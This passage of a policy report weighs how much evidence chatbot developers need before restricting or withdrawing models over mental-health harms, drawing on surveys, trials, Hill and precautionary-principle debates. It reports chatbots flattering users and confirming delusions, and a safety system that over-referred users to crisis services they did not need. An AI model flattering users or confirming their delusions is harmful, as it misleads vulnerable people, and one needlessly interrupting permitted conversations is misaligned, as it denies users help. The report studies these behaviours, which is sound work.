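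Among those who had asked, 92.7% in the first survey and 91.7% in the second called the advice somewhat or very helpful. These figures probably overstate how helpful users found it. In the second survey only 25% chose "very helpful", and people with a lukewarm opinion probably chose "somewhat helpful" because the only other choice was "not helpful". Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, gave 73 Belgian students who used chatbots this way a neutral option. A third chose it, and 53% rated the conversations helpful. McBain and colleagues add that users may be responding to a chatbot's flattery rather than to the quality of its advice.

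Nearly all the Belgian students used ChatGPT. Their most common reason for using a chatbot was that it was always available, and almost half found it easier to talk to than a person. More than half were or had been in therapy, and most of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot. In the later American survey, 63% of users had told nobody.

If a developer restricted a chatbot, a user who also sees a therapist would still have help. But McBain and colleagues report that 40% of American adolescents with a recent episode of major depression received no mental health care. If one of them had never told anyone about the chatbot, nobody else would know they had lost access to it.

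*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 adult students who used Replika, a companion app that once ran on OpenAI's technology. Thirty of them wrote, without prompting, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

These accounts are a weak signal of benefit, just as users' accounts of delusions are a weak signal of harm. The survey had no comparison group. It was open only to people who had used Replika for more than a month, so it missed anyone who had quit because the app upset them. More than a third of the participants reported no positive outcome. The researchers collected the data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. At that time, Replika immediately referred users to crisis services if they typed words related to suicide, depression or abuse. Because the 30 people were using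 an app that made these referrals, the survey is a poor argument against making them.

### What have trials of chatbots found?

Randomised trials have a comparison group, but most have tested chatbots designed as a treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) compared a therapy chatbot called Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved significantly more in the Therabot group. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because people often seek help when they feel worst. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected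 13 inappropriate answers.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. Chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups, which would leave the average user with milder symptoms than about 66% of people in a control group. They had almost no effect on anxiety. In eight of the ten trials, the chatbot selected its replies from a prepared set. Such a chatbot is unlikely to elaborate on a user's delusion, but it can't discuss a user's problems as flexibly as ChatGPT can.

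Trials of general chatbots are rarer and less encouraging. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to ChatGPT, a therapy app or no chatbot for three weeks. The ChatGPT group, which mostly used GPT-4o, improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the group without a chatbot on one depression questionnaire. The two groups did not differ significantly on a second depression questionnaire or on measures of anxiety and well-being. Testing four outcomes raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, and the one significant result would not have survived a standard correction for this. The therapy app did no better than ChatGPT, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

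*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger trials, with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers varied how hard it tried to befriend them. Friendlier versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation but made no difference to their emotional or social health after a month. Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to discuss politics.

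*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness.

None of these trials can show whether general chatbots help or harm distressed people overall. The trials of therapy chatbots tested a different kind of product, sometimes with staff monitoring participants for problems. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, and Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, so neither focused on the people with the most to gain or lose. All the trials were too small to detect rare harms or rare cases where a chatbot saves a life. Surveys like the one of Replika users include people who have been in crisis, but they can't show what would have happened to them without the chatbot.

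A developer is usually deciding whether to make a particular change to its chatbot, not whether to withdraw it, so it needs to know what users would lose from that change. For example, if OpenAI makes ChatGPT less willing to agree that strangers are following a user, someone grieving for a parent can still talk to it at three in the morning.

### Losing a companion overnight

The clearest evidence that acting too early can harm users comes from sudden changes to chatbots that people were attached to. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. About half of users had a romantic relationship with their Replika, and it began answering their advances with "let's change the subject".

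De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about the app. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it. Total posting also increased, but the negative share still rose from about a quarter to more than a third. The researchers found no similar rise in the same period of 2022 or after a different update.

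The closest thing to a health outcome is the share of posts about mental health, which rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). If these percentages refer to the same 12,793 posts, the count rose from about 4 to about 63. The most upset users were probably also the most likely to post, so the figures are weak evidence about the typical user. But some people wrote that they were suicidal, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old Replika.

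Replika was responding to a regulator's concern about children, not to a false alarm about mental health. But users could react similarly if a developer removed a feature because of a weak signal that it was causing delusions.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, without notice in August 2025 and with about two weeks' notice in early 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes reactions to the first withdrawal. Some people felt they had lost a trusted colleague. Others had spent a long time adapting their work to the model's behavior, and one called its sudden removal a huge blow to their business.

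For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and used an AI model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said no other model was an adequate replacement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, while several hundred thousand people were still choosing GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its retirement.

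These two studies show what some users thought, but they didn't measure users' health. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) aimed to test the campaign's claims and identified no earlier study that had done so, but it compared the models and didn't follow the people who lost access to one.

The trials by Kirk and colleagues suggest that people become more attached to a chatbot over time. Participants felt sadder at the end of conversations as the month went on, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The increase was steeper with friendlier models. This is a reason to act early in some cases. If a developer will eventually withdraw a very friendly model, users will probably find the loss easier after two months than after two years.

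### Refusals and hotline numbers

The standard response to users who seem to be at risk is now to show them the number of a crisis line. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that there is little evidence this works. He knows of only one study of whether people follow the advice. About a third of users said they would, but nobody checked how many did.

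Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that showing a hotline number at the first mention of distress can make some people feel ashamed or more hopeless, and can frustrate those who already know about the hotline. They think abruptly ending a conversation could have the same effects, and that fear of lawsuits will push developers to do both. Their article, an opinion piece by a law professor and a law student, gives no figures on how often people react this way.

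Chatbots can also do too little. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which gave an adequate response to a crisis. So a developer shouldn't assume its chatbot refers people too often just because some others do.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of over-referral at Grow Therapy, an American company that offers therapy patients an AI coach to use between sessions. Clinicians reviewing the coach's conversations noticed that its safety system was interrupting users who had panic-like symptoms and directing them to crisis services they didn't need. The company adjusted the system and says this reduced unnecessary interruptions without causing it to miss more serious cases. It published no figures for this, and three of the paper's five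 authors work there. The company found the problem only because clinicians were looking for unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies.

### Where do users go instead?

A restriction may also drive users to a product with fewer protections. Miers and Yeh say this happened on social media, where strict rules on discussing suicide pushed people into places with less oversight and support. They offer no data on whether chatbot users do the same.

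The harm to users who leave a chatbot would depend on where they go. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users, the best did far better than the worst. A user who left a cautious chatbot for a permissive one could therefore be in more danger, while one who called a friend instead might be better off.

There is little evidence on what users do after a developer makes a change. Scult and colleagues write that Grow Therapy's patients generally see the advantage of a supervised coach over a general chatbot, but those patients already have a therapist, unlike many ChatGPT users. Only 2.3% of the #keep4o posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, but that doesn't show how many people switched. A developer can count the users who leave after a change, but it has to ask them where they went. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended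 chat for teenagers would be a good case to study because it affected a large group at a known time.

### How often would a detector be wrong?

Some safety measures depend on a system that detects which users are at risk. Because few users are at risk, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. This may be true of OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share of a chatbot's million users are at risk of suicide, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

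- Of the 1,500 users at risk, it flags 1,425 and misses 75.
- Of the 998,500 users not at risk, it flags 9,985.

The detector produces 11,410 flags and only 1,425 are correct, or about one in eight. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of users not at risk | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
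| 5% of users are at risk, as might be true of a therapy app | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| Human reviewers confirm 90% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones | 1,283 | 499 | 72% |

Human review removes most of the errors in this example but raises the number of at-risk users who get no help from 75 to about 217. The row for the therapy app shows that a detector that works well there may not work as well in a general chatbot.

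Insel describes data from Slingshot, which makes a therapy chatbot called Ash. An AI model reviewed 20,000 conversations and flagged 800 as high risk, 456 of which Ash's own detector had already caught. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged only 80 to be high risk. The two systems disagreed on these 344 cases, so the AI reviewer was probably more accurate overall than this result suggests.

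Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on how the developer responds to a flag. With seven wrong flags for every correct one, a response does more good than harm only if it helps a person at risk more than seven times as much as it hurts a person flagged by mistake. A gentle check-in, in which the chatbot asks whether the user is safe, probably passes this test. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and some people flagged by mistake will be unhappy enough to welcome it. The check-in might fail the test if the chatbot asked so often that people stopped confiding in it.

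A call to the police is much harder to justify. For every person at risk, officers would visit seven people at home who were not. Some of those people would be frightened or humiliated, and a visit might not help the person who was at risk. Other users would hear about it and might stop telling the chatbot how they felt. Miers and Yeh say that fear of the police already stops some people from calling the American crisis line, even though the line treats police involvement as a last resort. With 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in late 2025, this detector would also produce an unmanageable number of wrong flags, about 8 million a week.

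OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature falls between these two extremes. A mistaken alert could embarrass the user or worry a friend, but the user agreed to the alerts in advance.

### Is the problem acting early or acting badly?

One reply is that many of these costs come from poor design. Replika could have warned its users before it changed their companions, and Grow Therapy adjusted its safety system without switching it off. Grow Therapy also matches the response to the danger. When the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the person is safe and suggests sources of support. It pauses the conversation and alerts the therapist only when the risk looks serious. Insel recommends that chatbots connect people directly to someone who can help, instead of only displaying a phone number.

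Users may also lose less when a chatbot is made less friendly than their first reactions suggest. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, participants initially rated friendlier models 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They did not find the friendlier models any more helpful. However, the participants who used a colder model had been using it from the start. People who lose a friendlier one may take longer to adjust, or may never adjust.

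Better design can't remove all the drawbacks of acting early. OpenAI gave users notice before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, yet #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement date. A developer that acts on a weak signal may not know which feature is causing the harm or which users are vulnerable. It may have to restrict a whole model for everyone, when a few more months of research would have let it correct one behaviour. It will also have had less time to find out whether the restriction hurts people.

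A developer can reduce this last problem with a randomised test, but it would need to follow up with everyone in both groups, including those who stop using the chatbot. Otherwise the people who lost the most might be missing from its data, and the change would look safer than it was.

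## How much evidence should each kind of action require?

A developer that hears reports of harm has many options between doing nothing and withdrawing its chatbot. Reading a sample of conversations has little effect on users, while removing a model that thousands of people rely on may hurt them even if the reports are correct, so it makes sense to require much more evidence for removal. The best-known argument for varying the standard of evidence comes from occupational medicine.

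### Hill's argument

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave a lecture on how to tell whether something in people's surroundings causes a disease. The lecture became famous for its nine considerations for judging this, such as whether the disease becomes less common when people avoid the suspected cause. He ended by discussing how sure people should be before they act.

Hill thought scientists should judge the evidence for a cause without regard to the consequences. But people who have to decide what to do can't ignore the consequences, and he gave examples of how this changes the standard:

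- On "relatively slight evidence", he might restrict a drug for morning sickness, because he thought no great harm would follow if the drug was in fact safe.
- On fair evidence, he might make a workplace replace an oil that probably causes cancer with one that doesn't.
- He wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

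The examples differ mainly in what people lose if the suspicion is wrong. A factory that switches oils can carry on working, but someone who gives up a daily pleasure loses it for no benefit. Even for the most intrusive measures, Hill warned against waiting until scientists had answered every critic. All scientific work is incomplete, he said, and this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

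In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) read this as an argument for comparing the expected gains and losses of each action. If there is an even chance that a chemical is dangerous, and manufacturers can easily replace it, they would let regulators ban it without waiting for a statistically significant result. They point out that keeping things as they are is also a decision. They also think that a strict demand for proof tempts researchers on both sides to manipulate their data, because so much depends on whether a result crosses the threshold.

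Phillips and Goodman are less impressed by the morning sickness example. Hill offered no evidence that women would lose little without the drug, and they note the irony that Bendectin, a popular morning sickness drug, later disappeared from the market and was then rehabilitated. A pregnant woman who can't keep food down may lose a great deal without treatment. Developers could easily make the same mistake with chatbots by looking hard for evidence that the product is harmful while assuming that the remedy is harmless.

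### Better safe than sorry?

The precautionary principle is an attempt to turn "better safe than sorry" into a rule for governments, and its versions differ greatly in strength. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, went further by calling for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

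In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the Rio version of the principle but considers it a truism. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that regulation creates risks too, so the strong version ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

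One of Sunstein's examples is drug approval. Long trials protect patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients may die waiting for a medicine that works. Another is the suspicion, unresolved when he wrote, that some antidepressants slightly raise the risk of breast cancer. Untreated depression is also dangerous, so avoiding the drugs may not be the cautious choice. Sunstein thinks people overlook such trade-offs because they focus on one danger at a time, often one that comes easily to mind, and because they care more about losing what they have than about missing a benefit.

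Noah Sachs gives the best reply in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He defends shifting the burden of proof because a manufacturer that has to show its product is safe enough has a reason to research the risks. If a regulator must prove that a product is dangerous before restricting it, the manufacturer may be better off not finding out. The main American law on toxic chemicals, passed in 1976, put the burden on the regulator. By 2011 the regulator had restricted only five chemicals under that standard, and basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had introduced. Sachs adds that the product need not stay off the market while the manufacturer does the research, since a regulator could require a warning or a partial restriction instead.

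This is a strong argument about who should collect the evidence, but it is less helpful about what to do before the evidence arrives. Sachs says legislators need not give a speculative risk of regulating the same weight as a documented risk of the product. That is reasonable for some chemicals, but with chatbots much of the evidence for both kinds of risk is weak.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be consistent, so the standard used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Steel is writing about environmental policy, but his test can be applied to chatbots. Thirty student users of the companion app Replika wrote that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. If a few dozen personal accounts of harm were enough to justify banning such an app, those 30 accounts would be enough to rule out the ban. A milder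 precaution, such as training the app to stop agreeing with delusions, could pass the test because it would probably leave those 30 users with most of what they valued. When several precautions pass, Steel prefers the one with the smallest drawbacks.

Other defenders say Sunstein is attacking a position few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal. That is probably right, but applying the principle still requires working out which risk is larger.

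### A rule for when to act

A simple formula can make this comparison explicit. It is an inference from Hill's argument, and neither he nor Phillips and Goodman wrote it in this form. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the product causes the harm;
- *h* is the amount of harm it does each month if so;
- *e* is the share of that harm an action would prevent;
- *c* is the amount of harm the action itself does each month.

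On average, acting prevents *p* × *h* × *e* units of harm a month and causes *c*. The developer should therefore act if *p* × *h* × *e* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*h* × *e*).

Suppose that, if a chatbot is to blame, it does 50 units of harm a month, where one unit is as bad as one psychiatric hospital admission. A change to the model would prevent 40% of this, or 20 units, but would also do 3 units of harm a month, spread across many users who would get less help. These numbers are invented. The developer should make the change if it thinks there is more than a 15% chance (3 ÷ 20) that the chatbot is the cause.

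This means acting even when the suspicion is probably wrong. If the chance of real harm is 20%, four out of five such changes would be false alarms. But each false alarm causes 3 units of harm a month, while each failure to act on a real harm adds a net 17 (the 20 units the change would have prevented, minus the 3 it would have caused). Four false alarms therefore cause 12 units of harm a month, less than the 17 from one failure to act.

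A stronger action may need more evidence even though it prevents more harm. Suppose that withdrawing the model would prevent 90% of the harm but cause 18 units of harm a month. Compared with doing nothing, withdrawal is worthwhile if *p* is above 40%. But the developer could change the model instead. Withdrawal prevents 25 more units a month than the change does if the chatbot is the cause, and it causes 15 more whether or not the chatbot is the cause, so it is better than the change only if *p* is above 60%. Between 40% and 60%, withdrawal is better for users than doing nothing but worse than the change, so a developer that compared it only with doing nothing would make the wrong choice.

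The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows the true numbers. A developer only has to judge whether *p* is above the threshold, but the threshold is uncertain too. If *e* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and *c* anywhere from 1 to 6, the threshold in the example could be as low as 3% or as high as 60%. Research on how an action affects users may therefore be as useful as research on whether the chatbot is harmful.

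The units also depend on a hidden value judgement about how many people losing a source of comfort would be as bad as one hospital admission. Adding up harm in this way ignores who suffers it, which is one of Sachs's objections to cost-benefit analysis. A developer could respond by giving extra weight to harm to children, for example. The formula can't settle disagreements about these value judgements, but a developer that published its numbers would let other people see what it had assumed.

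Some philosophers prefer rules that don't require a probability. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of changing the model is 33 units of harm a month, the 30 that the change fails to prevent plus the 3 it causes. The worst outcome of doing nothing is 50, so under maximin the developer should change the model. But the same would be true if the chance of harm were one in a thousand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a leading defender limits maximin to realistic threats and to cases where people care little about what they might give up. The second condition may not hold here, because many chatbot users care a great deal about what they might lose if the model changes.

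### What is waiting worth?

Some harm from an action happens only at the start. For example, users who lose an AI companion overnight may be very upset for a few weeks and then adjust. Suppose the change in the example causes 6 units of one-off harm, and that *p* is 20%. Each month, the change then prevents 4 units of harm on average and causes 3, for a net gain of 1.

If better evidence is 12 months away, acting now gains 12 units over that time and costs 6, so users are 6 units better off. If the evidence is only 3 months away, acting now gains 3 units and costs 6, and users are 3 units worse off. The developer would break even at six months. (The one-off cost matters slightly less than this suggests, because a developer that waits will still have to pay it later if the harm turns out to be real.)

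Waiting helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime. The value of information is how much, on average, learning it improves the outcome of a decision. The table covers 12 months of the example and assumes that a study costs nothing and gives a definite answer. A developer that waits makes the change only if the study confirms the harm, while one that acts now reverses the change if the study shows there is no harm.

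| When the study gives an answer | Average net benefit of waiting | Average net benefit of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 29.4 | 27.6 |
| After 9 months | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| Never | 0 | 6.0 |

If the three-month study confirms the harm, the change gains 17 units a month for the remaining nine months, minus the one-off 6, which comes to 147. There is a 20% chance of this, and 20% of 147 gives the figure of 29.4.

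If the study takes three months, waiting for it is slightly better than acting now. Having the study matters much more than the choice between waiting and acting, because without it the developer can do no better than 6. If the study takes nine months, the developer should make the change while it runs. If nobody is doing a study, waiting only prolongs the harm.

Sachs borrows the term "strategic ignorance" from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner to describe manufacturers that avoid testing their own products. Such a company can always say that the evidence is inconclusive, because it avoids the tests that could settle the question. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress in the spring of 2025, so whatever its motives, it could learn little from its own data by waiting. A developer that says it is waiting for evidence should be able to name the study, when its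 results are due, and which result would lead it to act.

If a developer changes the model for everyone at once, it also loses the comparison group it needs to tell whether the old version was harmful. It could keep a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks, but those users would then have a model it suspects is harmful. This is easier to justify when the chance of harm is 20% than when it is 90%.

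### When the remedy might backfire

The rule doesn't help much if nobody knows whether an action does more good than harm even when the suspicion is correct. The antidepressant warning had this problem. The FDA had fairly strong evidence that the drugs made some young people suicidal, so *p* was high, but nobody knew whether *e* and *c* were positive or negative.

Closer monitoring would have made *e* positive. The fall in prescribing made *c* positive if the drugs would have protected the patients who went without them, and negative if the drugs would have done those patients more harm than good.

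If *c* is negative, the action is worthwhile even if the product is harmless. This might be true of making a chatbot less flattering, for example, because some users might prefer it that way. A negative *e* means that the action increases the harm it was meant to prevent. Showing a crisis line's number at every mention of sadness could have this effect if it discouraged people from confiding in anyone.

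If *h* is 50, *p* is 90%, and the measure either prevents 20% of the harm or adds 10% to it, it will prevent 9 units a month or add 4.5. Both numbers grow as the developer becomes more certain that its chatbot is harmful. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average is a gain of 2.25 units a month, but that figure would be little more than a guess.

The developer should therefore study the remedy as well as the product. Meanwhile, it can favour measures that are unlikely to backfire, like the FDA's advice in March 2004 to watch young patients closely. Training a chatbot not to agree with users who say strangers are following them is probably another such measure, because few people benefit from having that belief confirmed.

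### How chatbots differ from drugs

Several differences between chatbots and drugs affect how much evidence a developer needs. The links to the terms of the formula below are inferences.

The most obvious difference is speed. OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, whereas the FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning nine years after its first communication about the drug. A developer that can quickly reverse an action taken on a false alarm limits how long users bear *c*, and often causes less one-off harm. It should therefore need less evidence than a drug regulator for a comparable action. The exception is a change that users experience as a loss, as with Replika, because restoring the old version can't undo their distress.

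**Randomised rollout** is an even bigger advantage. A developer can give a change to a random share of users to estimate *e* and *c* directly instead of guessing them, and can get evidence sooner. This works well for common outcomes, such as how often the chatbot agrees with a delusion or how users feel after a month, but suicide is too rare for it to work well.

**Access to conversations** helps a developer estimate *p* by showing whether the chatbot challenged a delusion or elaborated on it. News reports are a poor substitute. Hudon writes in his essay for Open Forum that only one case in his review of news coverage referred to formal clinical or police records. He compares the situation to thalidomide, but the limb defects thalidomide caused were otherwise very rare, so a few reports of them raised *p* much more than a few reports of psychosis can.

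Even a complete conversation doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that clinicians see patients but not the inner workings of the model, while developers have the conversations but lack clinical expertise. Regulators can enforce changes but have no signal to act on. The researchers propose that clinicians report cases through a shared system, developers and researchers use the reports to find and fix problems, and regulators check whether the fixes worked.

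**Privacy** limits how far developers can go with this. If they can't link conversations to medical records, studies take longer and waiting is worth less. If they do link them, users may fear exposure and stop confiding, which adds to *c*. Au Yeung and colleagues raise the possibility of secure logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that investigators could open after a serious incident, but acknowledge that these would carry serious privacy risks.

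Chatbots also have **no prescriber**. A doctor decides whether a patient should start an antidepressant and can check on them later. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries and further interviews. Most had started with practical tasks, such as work assignments, and drifted into discussing personal problems. Many did not notice the change, so there was no obvious moment for anyone to assess the risk.

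This could increase *h*, because vulnerable users may go unnoticed for longer. It also lowers *e* for warnings, since no professional is there to act on them. Changes to the model avoid that problem because they don't depend on anyone following advice. But *c* may be higher than for a drug, because no doctor is there to suggest an alternative. Several participants had stopped therapy because of cost or other barriers. The study recruited people who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, so it can't show how common any of this is among users in general.

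Constant model updates make estimates of *p* and *h* go out of date, so waiting for a long study is less valuable. Findings about features that many models share will stay relevant for longer. For example, Au Yeung and colleagues regard sycophancy as a general property of current models, and report that larger models were no less likely to reinforce delusions.

A chatbot has many more uses than a drug. The same model may help one person write software, another plan a funeral and a third get through a panic attack. A broad restriction therefore has a high *c*, because most of the people it affects were never at risk. A change aimed at one kind of answer has a much lower *c*, so a developer can justify it with much less evidence.

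**Commercial interest** can bias a developer's estimates of all the terms. A chatbot developer that profits from frequent use has an incentive to think that *p* is low and *c* is high. Drug companies have the same conflict, but they must submit their trial results to a regulator before they can sell a drug. Vecchione and colleagues argue that qualities that make a chatbot feel helpful, such as constant availability and validation, can also make it harder to leave. A fall in use after a change is therefore a poor measure of *c*, and lost revenue should not count towards it at all. Fear of lawsuits can bias a developer the other way, towards restricting harmless conversations.

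### A graded scheme

These differences generally lower the threshold for small, reversible changes and raise it for sweeping restrictions. Sunstein suggested matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence regulation. The scheme below extends his suggestion to chatbots. It is a proposal inferred from the formula and the drug record, not an existing standard, and the review dates are rough judgements.

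| Action | Evidence needed to start | Review date | When to stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log reports and keep the relevant data | One plausible report | Every month | Close the file and delete personal data if no similar reports arrive within a set period |
| Ask outside experts to review conversations | Several similar reports, or one severe and well-documented case | After 30 days | Close the signal if they find no worrying pattern; reopen it if new evidence appears |
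| Delay a launch | Testers' concerns or a poor result on a safety test | After 2 to 4 weeks | Launch if tests aimed at the concern find no problem |
| Make a reversible change to the model, with a random comparison group if possible | Proof that the chatbot behaves badly in conversations, and a plausible way for this to hurt users | After 4 to 8 weeks | Reverse it if behaviour doesn't improve enough, or if users who got the change do worse |
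| Respond to individual users who seem to be at risk | Tests showing how often the detector is wrong, and some evidence that the response helps | After 3 months | Scale it back if wrong flags exceed a set limit or users stop confiding |
| Set an age limit | Evidence of greater risk in that age group, failure of milder changes, and research on where users would go | After 6 months | Narrow or lift it if young people are no better off, or if many move to riskier products |
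| Withdraw an established model | A comparison showing that the model probably causes serious harm, and no milder change that would prevent most of it | After 1 month and 6 months | Restore access, at least for some users, if the replacement is no safer or those who lost the model do worse |

Developers needn't work through these steps in order. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user dangerous instructions, the developer should fix that at once. The developer doesn't need to know how often this happens or whether anyone has acted on the instructions, because users lose nothing of value when the chatbot stops giving them.

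The expert review would be more convincing if the reviewers didn't know which version of the model had produced each conversation, just as the experts who classified suicidal events for the FDA didn't know who had taken the drug. Reviewers should also read some ordinary conversations from similar users, so they can tell whether a worrying pattern is unusual.

A reversible change requires evidence about the chatbot's behaviour but not proof that the behaviour has made anyone ill. The invented example, with its threshold of 15%, belongs at this level. So does withdrawing a new update when users can go straight back to a good earlier version, as in Hill's example of a factory switching to a safer oil. Withdrawing a model that people have used for a year is different, because even a safer replacement may not be an adequate substitute for them.

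The evidence threshold is hardest to set for age limits. Harm to children reasonably gets extra weight, which increases *h* and lowers the threshold. But a teenager who loses access to a chatbot may lose their only source of support, and that harm deserves the same extra weight. An age limit based on little published evidence, like Character.AI's, is easier to defend if it is temporary and the company follows up with the teenagers it excludes.

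Review dates matter because measures based on weak evidence can easily outlast that evidence, as the suicidality warning on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs did. One solution is to let a measure expire unless the developer publishes a reason to renew it. But a developer could then get rid of a measure it disliked by not doing the research, which would be strategic ignorance again. For the gravest harms, the measure should stay in place until the promised study is finished. Steel makes the related point that comparisons between policies should not turn scientific uncertainty into a reason for continual delay.

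Developers should also publish their stopping rules before they see the results, so that they have less opportunity to choose a convenient standard. The formula can help set these rules. In the example, if *p* is 20%, the change has to prevent at least 30% of the harm to justify its monthly cost of 3 units, so the developer could commit to reversing the change if a trial shows that it reduces harmful answers by less than 30%. The trial should also measure how users are doing, because counts of harmful answers only approximate harm to users.

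## Who should decide, and what are lawmakers and regulators doing?

Chatbot developers have most of the data needed to judge a weak signal, but acting on it may cost them users and revenue. Regulators don't have that conflict of interest, but they usually can't see the conversations, the internal test results or the complaints. Drug regulators have more information because companies must give them trial results before a drug goes on sale and reports of suspected harm afterwards. No federal law in the United States requires developers of general chatbots to submit test results before release or reports of suspected harm afterwards.

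JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, finds little evidence on how particular design features affect the population's mental health. It acknowledges that lawmakers must weigh the risk of doing nothing against the risk of passing untested rules. It still recommends a law, because some users have suffered extreme harm that companies have not done enough to prevent voluntarily, and because companies hold information that independent researchers need. The second reason is stronger, because a duty to share data would be useful even if chatbots were harmless, since the data could help show that.

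### What does the law require now?

Legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Ten of the new laws have special rules for minors, partly because child safety is popular and partly because a December 2025 White House order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws made an exception for protecting children.

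Several states copied California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots. The law requires operators to have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also block sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the figures.

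Those figures will be hard to interpret. Referrals could rise because more users are in danger, because a company has improved its detector, or because its chatbot has started showing a hotline number to users who mention only a bad day. The reports also won't show what happened to users afterwards.

California's law has other weaknesses. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators added exemptions the industry had asked for, such as one for video games. JCOTS cites concerns that exemptions in such laws could cover some mainstream chatbots, and that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague. No technical agency exists to clarify these terms, and the attorneys general who enforce most state laws are often understaffed. Companies might also argue that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as speech, or protects users' right to read it.

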